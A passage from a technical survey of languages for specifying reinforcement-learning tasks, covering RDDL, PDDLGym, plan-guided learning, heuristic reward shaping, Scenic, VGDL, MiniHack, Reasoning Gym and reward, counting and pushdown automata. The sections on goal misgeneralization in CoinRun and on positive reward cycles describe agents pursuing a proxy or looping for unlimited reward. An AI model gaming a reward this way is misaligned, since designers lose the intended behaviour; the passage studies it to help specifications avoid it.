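               else if pick-up(?k) ^ near(?k) then Bernoulli(0.9)
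               else false
```

The prime marks the value at the next step, and "Bernoulli(0.9)" is true with probability 0.9. Another formula defines the reward.

*pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the language with a version of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. A cell is alive at the next step with probability 0.9 if the game's rules make it live or the agent sets it, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The reward is the number of living cells minus the number that the agent sets. Setting an isolated dead cell lowers the reward by 1 now and adds only 0.8 to the expected reward at the next step, so it is worthwhile only if the cell helps others to live later.

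RDDL also allows simultaneous actions. An agent that may set any number of cells on a nine-cell board has 2⁹ = 512 possible joint actions at each step. The user can limit how many cells the agent sets at once.

### Files that become simulators

Silver and Chitnis's PDDLGym uses PDDL files to run the environment, whereas in ordinary planning the planner reads the files and another system carries out the plan. PDDLGym takes an action from the agent, checks the action's preconditions, applies its effects and returns the new facts. The reward is 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise, so an agent in the key-and-door task receives no reward until it reaches the goal, as in *Door Key*.

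The conversion requires knowing which of an action's parameters the agent controls, and PDDL doesn't specify this. For example, "go-through" has three parameters, but the agent chooses only the door, because its current room and the door determine where it ends up. Silver and Chitnis recommend that users mark the parameters the agent controls, which in effect defines its set of actions.

pyRDDLGym, by Taitler and colleagues, does the same for RDDL. It also adds a way to end a run early, which the original language lacked and the hazard square requires. By default, the tool doesn't enforce RDDL's separate list of action preconditions. When an action is invalid, it prints a warning, replaces the action with a default value and continues. Any necessary tests should therefore be inside the formulas, as "near" is in the fragment above.

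The two tools also start runs differently. PDDLGym picks a problem file at random, and each environment has a separate set of problems for testing. PyRDDLGym always returns to the same initial state, so the user has to create several instances to vary the key's location.

The 2023 International Planning Competition used pyRDDLGym for a joint planning and learning track. According to the competition's *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track*, competitors could use the full RDDL model, unlike in other reinforcement learning competitions. The competition also released generators that produce new instances of all eight domains. A shared RDDL file makes it possible to compare a planner that reads the model with a learner that only interacts with the simulator.

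### Plans that supply the subtasks

Like a policy sketch, a plan is a list of subtasks, but each step in a plan has a testable result. An early system called PLANQ used this structure. A planner chose the high-level actions, and a separate Q-learning agent learned to carry out each one, as *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning* (2018) recounts.

Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, develop the idea for a robot in an office grid. The user states a goal such as "coffee delivered and mail delivered", and software generates the reward. They analyse three ways to do this:

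| Reward | Discounting | Claimed property of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| a cost for every step | none | reaches the goal with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost |
| 1 on reaching the goal | γ < 1 | reaches the goal with probability 1 in the fewest expected steps |
| 1 on reaching the goal | none | has the highest probability of reaching the goal |

The first two results assume that some policy always reaches the goal from every state. A hazard that ends the run violates this assumption. The claim about the fewest expected steps also fails when outcomes are random. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 or 21 with equal chance, an average of 11. If reaching the goal in n steps gives a discounted reward of γⁿ, with γ = 0.9, the expected discounted reward is about 0.35 for the first route and 0.50 for the second. The optimal policy therefore takes the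 second route, which is slower on average.

For each planning action, the user also specifies the condition that ends its skill. "Deliver coffee" requires the robot to have coffee, but its skill ends when the robot is at the office. "Deliver mail" ends under the same condition, so the two actions share one learned policy. The condition also defines a reward for training that policy.

A planner might return this plan for a delivery robot: get coffee, get mail, deliver coffee, deliver mail. Following this order strictly can waste time if the mail is closer. Illanes and colleagues therefore relax the plan into a partial order, which requires only that the robot get each item before delivering it. Six of the 24 possible orders satisfy this requirement, and the robot learns to choose among them based on its current position.

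They trained on four tasks in succession and carried the learned skills over from one to the next. On the fourth office task, the results were:

| Method | Training steps on this task | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-order plan | 70,000 | typically 10 steps longer than optimal |
| Same kind of skills, no plan | at least 1,800,000 | comparable, and later about 5 steps longer than optimal |
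| Q-learning without skills | 3,850,000 | optimal |

The comparison with Q-learning is uneven because the skills could already have had 15 million steps of practice, as each task allowed five million training steps. The learner in the second row also kept its skills between tasks, so comparing against it gives better evidence of the plan's effect. The plan cut training on the new task by a factor of about 25. But a plan, like a partial program, can exclude the best policy, and the learner without the plan eventually found slightly better routes.

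### Impossible steps and missing facts

A plan can be correct according to the planning model but impossible to carry out. In the PDDL files above, the agent can pick up any key in its room. If hazard squares surround the key, no policy can reach it, yet the planner will still begin every plan with "pick up the key".

Time limits can detect this problem. In *SAGE* (2022), the planner passes its steps one at a time to a learned controller, and the whole plan counts as failed if any step takes too long. *SDRL* (2018) goes further by estimating the value of each step from the rewards the controller earned while practising the subtasks. The planner uses these values to make a new plan, so it can switch to a second key if the building has one, much as DiRL abandons an impossible edge.

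A plan can fail even when every skill works, because the planning model may omit a side effect. Illanes and colleagues also tested a crafting game in which the agent automatically turns wood into a plank when it crosses a square with a tool bench. If the agent has collected wood and next needs iron, the quickest route to the iron may cross the bench. The agent then gets the iron but loses the wood that a later step requires. The planning model doesn't include this effect, which depends on the route the agent takes rather than on which action the plan names.

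Following a strict plan gave reasonable results in this game after little training, but the partial-order version did no better than learning without a plan. Illanes and colleagues then added a monitor that works backwards through the plan to find what each remaining portion requires. At each decision, it selects the shortest remaining portion that can still succeed, so the agent skips steps it no longer needs and repeats steps that have been undone. The monitor clearly improved the partial-order version, but it still didn't reach high-quality policies. Repeating a step doesn't help if the agent then takes the same route over the bench.

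### Remaining steps as a shaping reward

Planning models can also guide a learner that chooses its own actions. *Learning from Less* (2025) uses a planner called Dylan as a reward model. Dylan selects the plan with the highest estimated probability of success, and the agent earns planning rewards only when it completes that plan's steps in order. The agent therefore earns no planning reward for progress along a different route.

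An estimate of the distance to the goal avoids this restriction because it has a value in every state. Planners routinely compute such estimates, called heuristics, by solving an easier problem in which actions add facts but never delete them. One heuristic, $h^{\text{add}}$, assigns a cost of 0 to each goal fact that is already true. For any other goal fact, it considers each action that makes the fact true, adds the action's cost to the costs of its preconditions, and takes the smallest total.

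In the key-and-door files, entering room B costs 1 plus the cost of an open door, which costs 1 plus the cost of holding the key, which costs 1. The estimate is therefore 3 at the start. Let the potential be the negative of the estimate, $\Phi(s) = -h(s)$. Without discounting, the shaping reward for a step is

$$F = \Phi(s')-\Phi(s) = h(s)-h(s').$$

| Action | Estimate before | Estimate after | Shaping reward |
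|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the key | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| open the door | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| go through | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| put the key down before opening the door | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Picking up the key and putting it down again earns a total of zero (1 − 1), as does any other cycle. Once the door is open, putting the key down leaves the estimate at 1 and incurs no penalty.

The estimate can be too high or too low. If one key opens two doors and both must be open, $h^{\text{add}}$ counts picking up the key twice and returns 4 when 3 actions are enough. A related heuristic, $h^{\text{FF}}$, collects the required actions in a set and counts each only once. Both heuristics can underestimate because they don't count return trips. In the easier problem, an agent that leaves a room still counts as being there.

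*Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (Gehring, Asai and colleagues, 2021) uses these heuristics to help a neural network learn a better estimate. Each step has a reward of −1. With no discounting, a perfect heuristic adds 1 to the reward for every step along a shortest plan, so the total is 0 and the network has nothing left to learn. With an imperfect heuristic, the network only has to learn the correction.

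With discounting, the cost of an h-step path is $(1-\gamma^h)/(1-\gamma)$ instead of h. For γ = 0.9, fifty steps cost about 9.95. Gehring and colleagues convert the planner's estimate with the same formula, which also makes infinite estimates at dead ends finite. Their experiments used γ = 0.999999, so the formula changed an estimate of 50 by only about 0.001 and mainly affected dead ends.

They trained on small problems and tested on larger ones. In the block-stacking domain, for example, training used two to six blocks and testing used 10 to 50. The learned estimate guided a search that could evaluate at most 100,000 states per problem, so the experiment measures how well learning helps a planner, not how well a trained policy acts. The table shows the number of test problems solved, with averages over 20 runs for the learned estimates:

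| Domain | Test problems | $h^{\text{add}}$ alone | Learned with shaping from $h^{\text{add}}$ | Learned without shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 250 | 126 | 187 | 73 |
| Ferry | 250 | 138 | 234 | 40 |
| Parking | 700 | 607 | 619 | 1 |
| Logistics | 250 | 106 | 54 | 0 |

Shaping helped in all four domains, but in logistics the planner's original estimate worked better than the learned one. The loss was larger with $h^{\text{FF}}$, where replacing the original estimate with the learned one reduced the number of solved problems from 243 to 80 in logistics and from 222 to 163 in the satellite domain. Shaping did help the agent explore in logistics, where it reached the goal about 500 times during training with either heuristic and 93 times without one, but more successes on small problems evidently didn't guarantee a good estimate for large ones.

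### How quickly the problems grow

A short PDDL file can describe a very large problem. If each of an action's three parameters can be any of 50 objects, the action has 50³ = 125,000 instances. Types reduce this number. If the 50 objects are 10 keys, 20 doors and 20 rooms, "open-door" has 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 instances and "go-through" has 20³ = 8,000. Most of these instances are invalid at any given moment, but the software has to find the valid ones.

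Silver and Chitnis warn that this check can noticeably slow PDDLGym on large problems. With random actions, their environments ran at 97 to 18,632 steps per second. At the lowest speed, a million training steps would take almost three hours.

The network used by Gehring and colleagues has a similar problem because it stores values for every ordered group of up to three objects. The largest satellite test problem has 246 objects and therefore almost 15 million ordered triples. To save memory, they used a shallower network for satellite and logistics. The losses with $h^{\text{FF}}$ also occurred in these domains, so the shallower network may have contributed to them, though the experiments don't test this.

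### Stating only part of what is known

A planner needs a complete model before it can find a plan, as DTGolog does. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2022), in *RLang*, present a language for users who know only some facts about a task. An RLang program can describe parts of the reward, the environment's behaviour and the policy. For the key-and-door grid, it might include:

```
ActionRestriction avoid_hazard:
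    if (position + [0, 1]) in hazard_squares:
        Restrict up

Option open_door:
    init has_key and beside_door
    Execute toggle
    until door_open

Effect main:
    if at_goal:
        Reward 1
```

The first part removes a dangerous action, the second defines a skill with its start and end conditions, and the third gives a reward. The compiler turns the program into functions that a learning algorithm can query. If the program doesn't cover a case, the function returns "unknown", and the agent has to learn the answer. In a PDDL initial state, by contrast, any unlisted fact is false.

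Each RLang statement can use only the current state, the action and the next state, so a reward can depend on the order of events only if the state records progress.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested different kinds of knowledge with different learning algorithms:

| Environment | Knowledge in the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with lava | effects of moves, rewards | high returns early in training |
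| Taxi | walls, picking up and dropping off, rewards | faster learning |
| Crafting game | start and end conditions for skills | learned a task that the agent without the program did not |
| Lunar Lander | a rough landing policy | better performance than learning from scratch |

In the lava grid, the program predicts that every move works, although a third of them fail and send the agent to a random neighbouring square. This knowledge was useful despite being inaccurate, but the informed agent also took exploratory actions at a rate of only 1%, compared with 10% for the ordinary agent. Taking fewer random steps near lava would raise returns on its own, so it is unclear how much the program helped. In the crafting game, the comparison agent had no division into skills. The experiment therefore shows that the skill structure helped, but it doesn't compare RLang with other ways of supplying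 that structure.

Some knowledge can leave an agent little to learn. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, a two-rule policy pushes left when the car is moving left and pushes right otherwise. It averaged a score of −119 over 100 episodes, close to the −110 at which the task counts as solved.

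## Languages that describe distributions of training tasks

A PDDL problem file describes a single building. To train an agent for many buildings, the user needs a text that says which buildings can occur and how often. This text is part of the task, because the learner maximises its average return over the situations it meets:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim D}\big[J_m(\pi)\big].$$

Here D is the distribution the text defines, m is one situation drawn from it, and $J_m(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in that situation.

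Suppose a short route to the goal takes 10 steps and a long one takes 20. In some buildings, the short route contains a hazard that the agent can't see in advance. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the long route always gives a return of 0.82, while the short route gives 0.90 if it is clear and 0 if it isn't. If 5% of training buildings have the hazard, the short route averages 0.86 and the agent learns to take it. If 20% have it, the average falls to 0.72 and the agent learns to take the long route, even though the reward function is the same.

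### Scenic: random scenes from a short program

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language for describing such distributions. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced it to generate training and test images for networks that detect cars. With a library that defines the objects and rooms, a program for a continuous version of the key-and-door task could begin:

```
ego    = Agent on room_a
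key    = Key on room_a
hazard = Hazard ahead of key by Range(1, 3)
require (distance from ego to key) > 4
```

The first two lines place the agent and the key at random points in room A. The third puts the hazard 1 to 3 metres north of the key, since objects face north by default. The last line rejects scenes in which the agent starts within 4 metres of the key. By default, Scenic also requires that objects lie inside the workspace, do not overlap, and are visible from the object called "ego". The user can turn off the visibility requirement for a key that should start out of sight.

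Spatial relations take less code in Scenic than in an ordinary program. To place a car half a metre to the left of a kerb, a programmer would ordinarily have to choose the car's model, look up its width, and compute where its centre goes. In Scenic, the user writes "left of" and a distance, and the interpreter works out the order of these calculations. Two more lines make the car badly parked, at an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to the kerb.

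### What a requirement costs

Scenic uses rejection sampling to satisfy requirements. The sampler draws a complete scene, checks every requirement, and starts again if one fails, so it never stops if no scene can meet them all. If a fraction q of draws passes, each accepted scene takes 1/q draws on average. With a requirement that 1% of draws meet, the average is 100 draws per scene, and about 37% of scenes need more than that. Two independent requirements of this kind would require an average of 10,000 draws.

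This procedure samples from exactly the distribution the user specified, as conditioning does in other probabilistic programs. All the reasonable scenarios Fremont and colleagues tried needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds. That is fast enough for a few thousand images but can be slow for reinforcement learning. Training for five million steps in runs of 100 steps, with a new scene for each run, requires 50,000 scenes. At two seconds each, generating them one at a time takes about 28 hours, though the user can generate them before training or in parallel.

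The sampler saves some draws by first removing positions that can't work. On a road 6 metres wide, the centre of a car 2 metres wide must lie in the middle 4 metres, so the sampler can ignore the outer third of the road. This pruning reduced the number of draws by a factor of 3 or more in some scenarios.

A soft requirement, written `require[0.5]`, is enforced with probability 0.5. Fremont and colleagues state that the condition then holds in at least half of the scenes. This is true if the sampler decides once per scene whether to enforce the condition and keeps that decision through every rejected draw. If 10% of draws meet the condition, it then holds in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of scenes. If the sampler decided again after each rejection, the condition would hold in only 18% of scenes, because draws are accepted far more often when it isn't enforced.

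### Rare events

An event with probability 0.001 appears at least once in 1,000 independent scenes with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each scene, more than a third of training sets with 1,000 scenes will not include it. A set needs about 3,000 scenes for a 95% chance of including the event at least once, and one example is rarely enough for an agent to learn from. With a scenario language, the user can write a program for the rare event and mix its scenes into the training set in any proportion.

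Fremont and colleagues tested this with images in which one car partly hides another. They replaced 5% of 5,000 training images with such scenes and averaged the results of eight training runs. On test images with overlapping cars, precision (the share of detections that were correct) rose from 62.8% to 68.9%. On ordinary images it stayed at about 73%.

The network can detect whether two cars overlap, so it can treat the two kinds of image differently. But an agent that can't recognise the rare case has to behave the same way in both cases. In the example with two routes, suppose 5% of real buildings have the hazard, but the user raises this to 20% in training. The agent then learns to take the long route, which is the worse choice in real use. The user can correct for this by weighting runs with the hazard by 5/20 = 0.25 and the others by 95/80, or about 1.19.

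### Moving agents and soccer

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper also called *Scenic*, added objects that act over time. The user gives each one a behaviour, a function that issues actions at every time step and can make random choices. Interrupts set priorities among behaviours. For example, a car can follow its lane, overtake when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead, and avoid a collision when one is less than 5 seconds away. When an interrupt ends, the earlier behaviour resumes where it stopped, whereas an ordinary behaviour tree starts again from the root.

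Requirements can also cover a whole run, such as "the car eventually enters the intersection". The sampler can check this only by running the simulation, so if 1% of runs meet the requirement, it takes 100 simulations on average to get each accepted run. Such requirements are also risky in reinforcement learning because, if the learner controls the car, the sampler discards every run in which the car stalls before the intersection, and the learner never trains on those failures.

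*Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (Azad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) connects Scenic to a soccer simulator. Each program sets the starting positions, the behaviour of the players the learner doesn't control, the rewards, and the conditions that end an episode. Specifying behaviour is useful because the simulator's built-in players don't always do what a scenario calls for. In a scenario about defending against crosses, the built-in opponents passed the ball around instead of crossing it, so the researchers programmed the cross and the runs into the penalty area.

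The 32 published scenarios include 13 small games in which agents trained for 5 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was +1 for scoring a goal and -1 for conceding one, and each episode ended after a goal. Over ten training runs per scenario, agents averaged a reward of about 0.5 on an easy crossing task and learned almost nothing on a hard one.

Azad and colleagues then changed the starting positions but kept the formations and behaviours. In a pass-and-shoot task, agents had scored about 0.6 on the left side of the field but failed on the mirrored right side. Scores dropped clearly on most attacking tasks but only a little on several defending tasks. The researchers suggest that the difference arose because the defending tasks had more varied starting positions. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since attacking and defending differ in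 other ways.

They also used Scenic to find and repair a weakness in an existing agent. The agent won full games by an average of 6.99 goals, but in a scenario with unmarked teammates near the opponent's goal, it averaged only 0.1 out of a possible 1. After 5 million more training steps on a mirrored version of the scenario, it averaged 0.67 on the original. The comparison includes no agent that trained equally long on ordinary play, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

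Scenic can also describe a player's policy. For five difficult scenarios, the researchers wrote simple policies, recorded 8,000 samples of play from each, and trained agents to imitate them before reinforcement learning. These agents did clearly better than agents trained without demonstrations in three scenarios and about the same in two.

### Languages for games and levels

Scenic leaves the laws of the simulated world to the simulator. The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) lets the user write these laws too. Schaul, in *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning*, describes a version for two-dimensional games. A level file draws the map with one character per square, and a game file defines the objects, the effects of collisions, and the ways the game can end. One of his examples is close to the key-and-door task:

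| Collision | Effect |
|---|---|
| player without key, key | the player becomes a "player with key" |
| player without key, goal | the player steps back |
| player with key, goal | the goal disappears |
| player, monster | the player disappears |

The player wins when no goals remain and loses when no player remains. The player's type records whether it has the key. Each of Schaul's example games can be described in at most 40 lines. From 2014, researchers used VGDL games in a competition for general game-playing agents, according to *General Video Game AI* (2018). But a level file fixes where everything starts, so a varied training set requires many files or a program that writes them.

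MiniHack, by contrast, randomizes the levels and keeps the rules fixed. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk and colleagues, 2021) turns the level files of the dungeon game NetHack into training environments. The file format has variables, loops, conditions and probabilities. In one example, a few lines draw two rivers of lava, water or ice, add two random monsters, and turn 5% of the floor into trees. The user can choose from more than 580 types of monster and 450 items, but NetHack determines what they do. Outside the level file, a Python component called RewardManager links rewards to events such as eating an apple.

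*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) varies both the rules, which change the world, and the goal, which only tests it. In one task, the agent must put a red circle next to a green circle, but the grid contains no red circle. A rule creates one when the agent places a blue pyramid next to a purple square. Another rule is a trap that uses up the purple square and makes the task impossible. The agent sees neither the rules nor the goal and has to discover them over repeated trials.

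A generator builds these tasks backwards from a goal, picking rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the inputs to those rules. If the rules form a full tree with two layers, the task has six rules and starts with eight objects. Nikulin and colleagues published sets of up to three million tasks, with as many as 18 rules in a task. *XLand-100B* (2024), a dataset built on this environment, likewise describes combinations of rules and goals as a way to vary dynamics and reward.

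| Language | Layout and objects | Laws of the world | Goal or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic | random, with spatial relations and requirements | mostly fixed by the simulator, but the user can program other agents | programmable in the soccer version |
| VGDL | fixed by each level file | collision effects chosen by the user | conditions for winning and losing |
| MiniHack | random | fixed by NetHack | set in Python, outside the level file |
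| XLand-MiniGrid | random positions on a chosen grid | rules vary between tasks | goals vary between tasks |

### The coin that never moved

Varying one part of a task during training doesn't make up for keeping another part constant. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the obstacles varied but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

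In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same return, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This lowers the average return of an agent that always runs to the end by at most 0.2 out of 10, but that small difference was enough to change what most agents learned.

The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere in training. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could also collect coins elsewhere. But Langosco and colleagues found that a maze-running agent trained to reach cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on the location unless the region containing the cheese was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) claims correct generalisation without random coins in the rewarded training levels,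 but its agent continued to learn, without reward, in the changed levels.

The frequency of objects in training levels can have a similar effect. In another maze, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing.

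### Choosing which tasks to train on

A curriculum changes the distribution D during training, usually from easy tasks to hard ones. The learner for policy sketches trained on short sketches before longer ones. In a scenario language, a curriculum can adjust any number in the program, such as the size of a maze or the frequency of hazards. A separate program can also choose the tasks. Samvelyan and colleagues demonstrate MiniHack with PAIRED, an algorithm in which one learner designs levels that a second agent can solve but the agent in training can't yet.

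A curriculum can only change how often the agent meets tasks the language can already express. If every program places the coin at the right-hand end, no choice among those programs will teach the agent to look for it elsewhere. The user has to let the coin's position vary.

A large number of tasks doesn't remove this limit. When Nikulin and colleagues left some types of goal out of training, agents did much worse on tasks with those goals than on the training tasks, even in the simplest benchmark. In a separate run with no goal types left out, agents were still far from optimal on the most varied benchmark after a trillion steps.

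### Generated problems for language models

Developers of language models use the same idea for text problems. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 problem generators in areas such as algebra, logic and games. Each generator comes with a program that provides the reward by checking the answer. The user can set the difficulty (for example, the number of nodes in a graph), the problem's structure, and stylistic details such as variable names.

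These settings can matter as much as the choice of task. When the researchers switched from easy to hard settings, the score of o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, fell by 71.9% on code problems and 33.8% on graph problems.

One experiment tested a curriculum for spelling words backwards. Training began with three-letter words, and the words got longer whenever the model's performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. This model learned faster than one that trained on all lengths from the start, and it ended with better results even on the longest words.

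One possible reason is that the learning algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem, so it learns nothing about correctness when all of them are right or all are wrong. With eight independent answers per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time produces both right and wrong answers in only about 8% of cases, compared with 94% for a model that succeeds 70% of the time. The experiment covers a single simple task, so it is weak evidence for curricula in general.

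Training on one kind of problem sometimes helped with another. These results are for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithms | algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| algorithms | geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| games | algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| logic | games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| algebra | grid puzzles (ARC) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

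A task language therefore limits what a model practises, but the model may still improve on problems that the language doesn't cover. Some of that improvement may come from better formatting, because training also rewarded answers in the expected format, and a checker can reject a correct answer that it can't parse.

On existing benchmarks, training on generated mathematics problems raised the same model's score on MATH from 48.5% to 58.2%. A Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points on MATH, and both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The three smaller gains are within sampling error.

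*RLVE* (2025) extends the approach to 400 hand-built environments. In one, the model has to sort a list by reasoning, although a program would sort it faster and more reliably. The task is meant to teach reasoning steps that may be useful elsewhere.

A packaged task for an agent that works on a computer typically combines an instruction, an environment with the necessary files and software, and a checker that inspects the result. For example, the instruction could be to repair a program, the environment could contain the faulty code, and the checker could run tests on the repaired version. Each package defines a single task, so a developer who wants a distribution needs a collection of packages or a generator that varies their contents.

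Language models can also write environments, including tasks that no setting of an existing generator would produce. In *Game Generation via Large Language Models* (2024), a model writes both the rules and the levels of a game in VGDL from a prompt. A parser can reject a malformed game, but it will accept one that can't be won because walls surround the key. Schaul's software can save and restore a game's state, so a search program can look for a winning sequence of moves before any agent trains on the game. If the game is large, a failed search doesn't prove that it can't be won.

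## What can be checked in a task language and what is lost in a general program

Training on a game that nobody can win is wasted effort, and so is training on a task whose text contradicts itself. A designer may therefore want answers to four questions before training starts:

- Can any run do the task?
- Do two specifications accept the same runs?
- Does one specification imply another, so that every run satisfying the first also satisfies the second? AutoSpec guarantees this for its repairs.
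- Can an agent collect unlimited reward by going round in a cycle?

A question is decidable for a language if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every text in that language. The table gives standard results from computability theory for runs of unlimited length, with each predicate treated as a label that the automaton reads.

| Language | Can any run succeed? | Same runs? | Implication? | Unlimited reward? |
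|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic graph, as in SPECTRL | decidable | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Finite automaton | decidable | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Deterministic automaton with one stack | decidable | decidable | undecidable | decidable |
| Automaton with two counters | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| General program | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

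### Comparing two finite automata

Suppose one specification requires the key and then the goal, and another requires both in either order. The first automaton remembers whether the agent has the key and whether it has finished. The second remembers which of the two places the agent has visited. A checker runs both on the same events and lists every pair of states they can reach:

| Events so far | First automaton | Second automaton |
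|---|---|---|
| none | no key | nothing visited |
| key | has key | key visited |
| goal | no key | goal visited |
| goal, key | has key | both visited, accepts |
| key, goal | done, accepts | both visited, accepts |

The automaton for "either order" accepts every run that the automaton for "key, then goal" accepts, so "key, then goal" implies "either order". The reverse implication fails, and the checker can give the designer the run "goal, key" as a counterexample. Two specifications are equivalent if each implies the other. To find out whether a task can be done at all, the checker looks for a reachable accepting state.

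Decidable questions can still take a lot of computation to answer. In a SPECTRL graph, a run may match several paths at once, so a straightforward comparison tracks sets of vertices. A graph with 30 vertices has about a billion such sets.

Whether two specifications are equivalent also depends on the environment. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that several reward machines can encode the same reward function for an environment. They agree on every event sequence the environment can produce but may differ on others. In *Door Key*, the agent can't reach the goal before the key, so the two specifications above are equivalent there. A checker that compares only the specifications will report a difference that never appears in training.

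### Positive cycles

The following reward automaton pays the agent for opening the door and entering room B, and charges it for undoing this progress:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| door closed | open door | door open | 1 |
| door open | close door | door closed | −1 |
| door open | enter room B | in room B | 2 |
| in room B | leave room B | door open | −2 |
| in room B | close door | door closed | −2 |
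| in room B | reach goal | done | 10 |

The rewards for opening and closing the door cancel out, as do those for entering and leaving the room. But opening the door, entering room B and closing the door from inside earns 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and returns the automaton to its first state. A designer who checks only the two pairs, as one would for the pick-up-and-drop cycle, will miss this longer cycle.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for graphs with positive and negative weights, finds such cycles. It computes the largest total reward with which each state can be reached, and allows one more transition in each round:

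| Round | Door closed | Door open | In room B | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

With four states, a path that never repeats a state has at most three transitions. The total for "door open" still rises in round 4, so a positive cycle must exist. The check must include transitions from a state to itself, since *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) notes that reward machines can give rewards there too. A reward of 0.1 for every step spent waiting at the door is enough to create a positive cycle.

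A positive cycle in the automaton is only a warning, because the agent may not be able to repeat it in the environment. To repeat this one, the agent has to reopen the door from inside, walk out and come back in. If the door locks permanently when it closes, the agent can't repeat the cycle.

Even if the agent can repeat a cycle, finishing the task may earn more. With γ = 0.99, and counting each lap as a single reward of 1, endless laps are worth about 17 if a lap takes six steps and about 5.5 if it takes 20. The goal is worth 10, so circling forever is better in the first case and finishing is better in the second.

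If the environment is small and fully known, the designer can run the cycle check on pairs of environment and automaton states. In a larger one, finding a cycle with a net gain in reward confirms the problem, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out. SPECTRL avoids the problem by giving one reward at the end of a run.

### Counters

A finite automaton can't check that an agent visits C exactly as often as it visited A if the number of visits is unlimited. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding counters. A transition can add or subtract a constant from a counter and test whether the counter is zero. For the sequence A, A, B, C, C, the counter rises to 2, stays at 2 for B, and falls back to 0, when the agent gets its reward. The same automaton works for any number of visits, while a reward machine needs more states as the maximum number grows.

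In one test, an agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item, and delivers everything. The automaton needs two counters and three non-final states, however much mail there is. Agents using it learned faster than agents using reward machines.

The learning problem can still be large when the description is short, because the agent has to distinguish the counter values. An automaton with three states and two counters, each ranging from 0 to 40, has 3 × 41² = 5,043 combinations of state and counter values for every environment state.

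An automaton with two counters can simulate any computer, so all four questions become undecidable. Limiting runs to a fixed number of steps, as Bester and colleagues do, makes them decidable again. No counter can then exceed the step limit times the largest amount one transition adds, so the automaton has finitely many configurations and a checker can treat it as a large finite automaton.

### Stacks

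Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, use a stack instead, a memory in which only the top item can be removed. A deterministic automaton with one stack can express more than an automaton with one counter but less than one with two. In their main example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path:

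| Event | Stack afterwards, top item first |
|---|---|
| move up | up |
| move right | right, up |
| find treasure | right, up |
| move left | up |
| move down | empty |

On the way back, each move has to reverse the top item, which the machine then removes.

An algorithm can still determine whether such a machine accepts at least one run. Implication is harder to check because the comparison used for finite automata would need both machines' stacks at once, and a machine with two stacks or two counters can simulate any computer. Equivalence of deterministic machines was an open problem for about thirty years, until Géraud Sénizergues proved it decidable in 1997.

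The size of the stack also affects learning. A stack that holds up to ten moves in four directions can take 1,398,101 forms, but its top item has only five possible values, counting an empty stack. In the maze task, the top item is enough to choose the next move home. Agents that saw only this item learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, while agents that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest.

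Counting automata did no better. They had to encode the path as a single large number and could change it only by adding constants, which took an exponentially growing number of operations. Varricchione and colleagues suspect that many episodes ran out of computing time, which would mean that these slow updates caused part of the failure.

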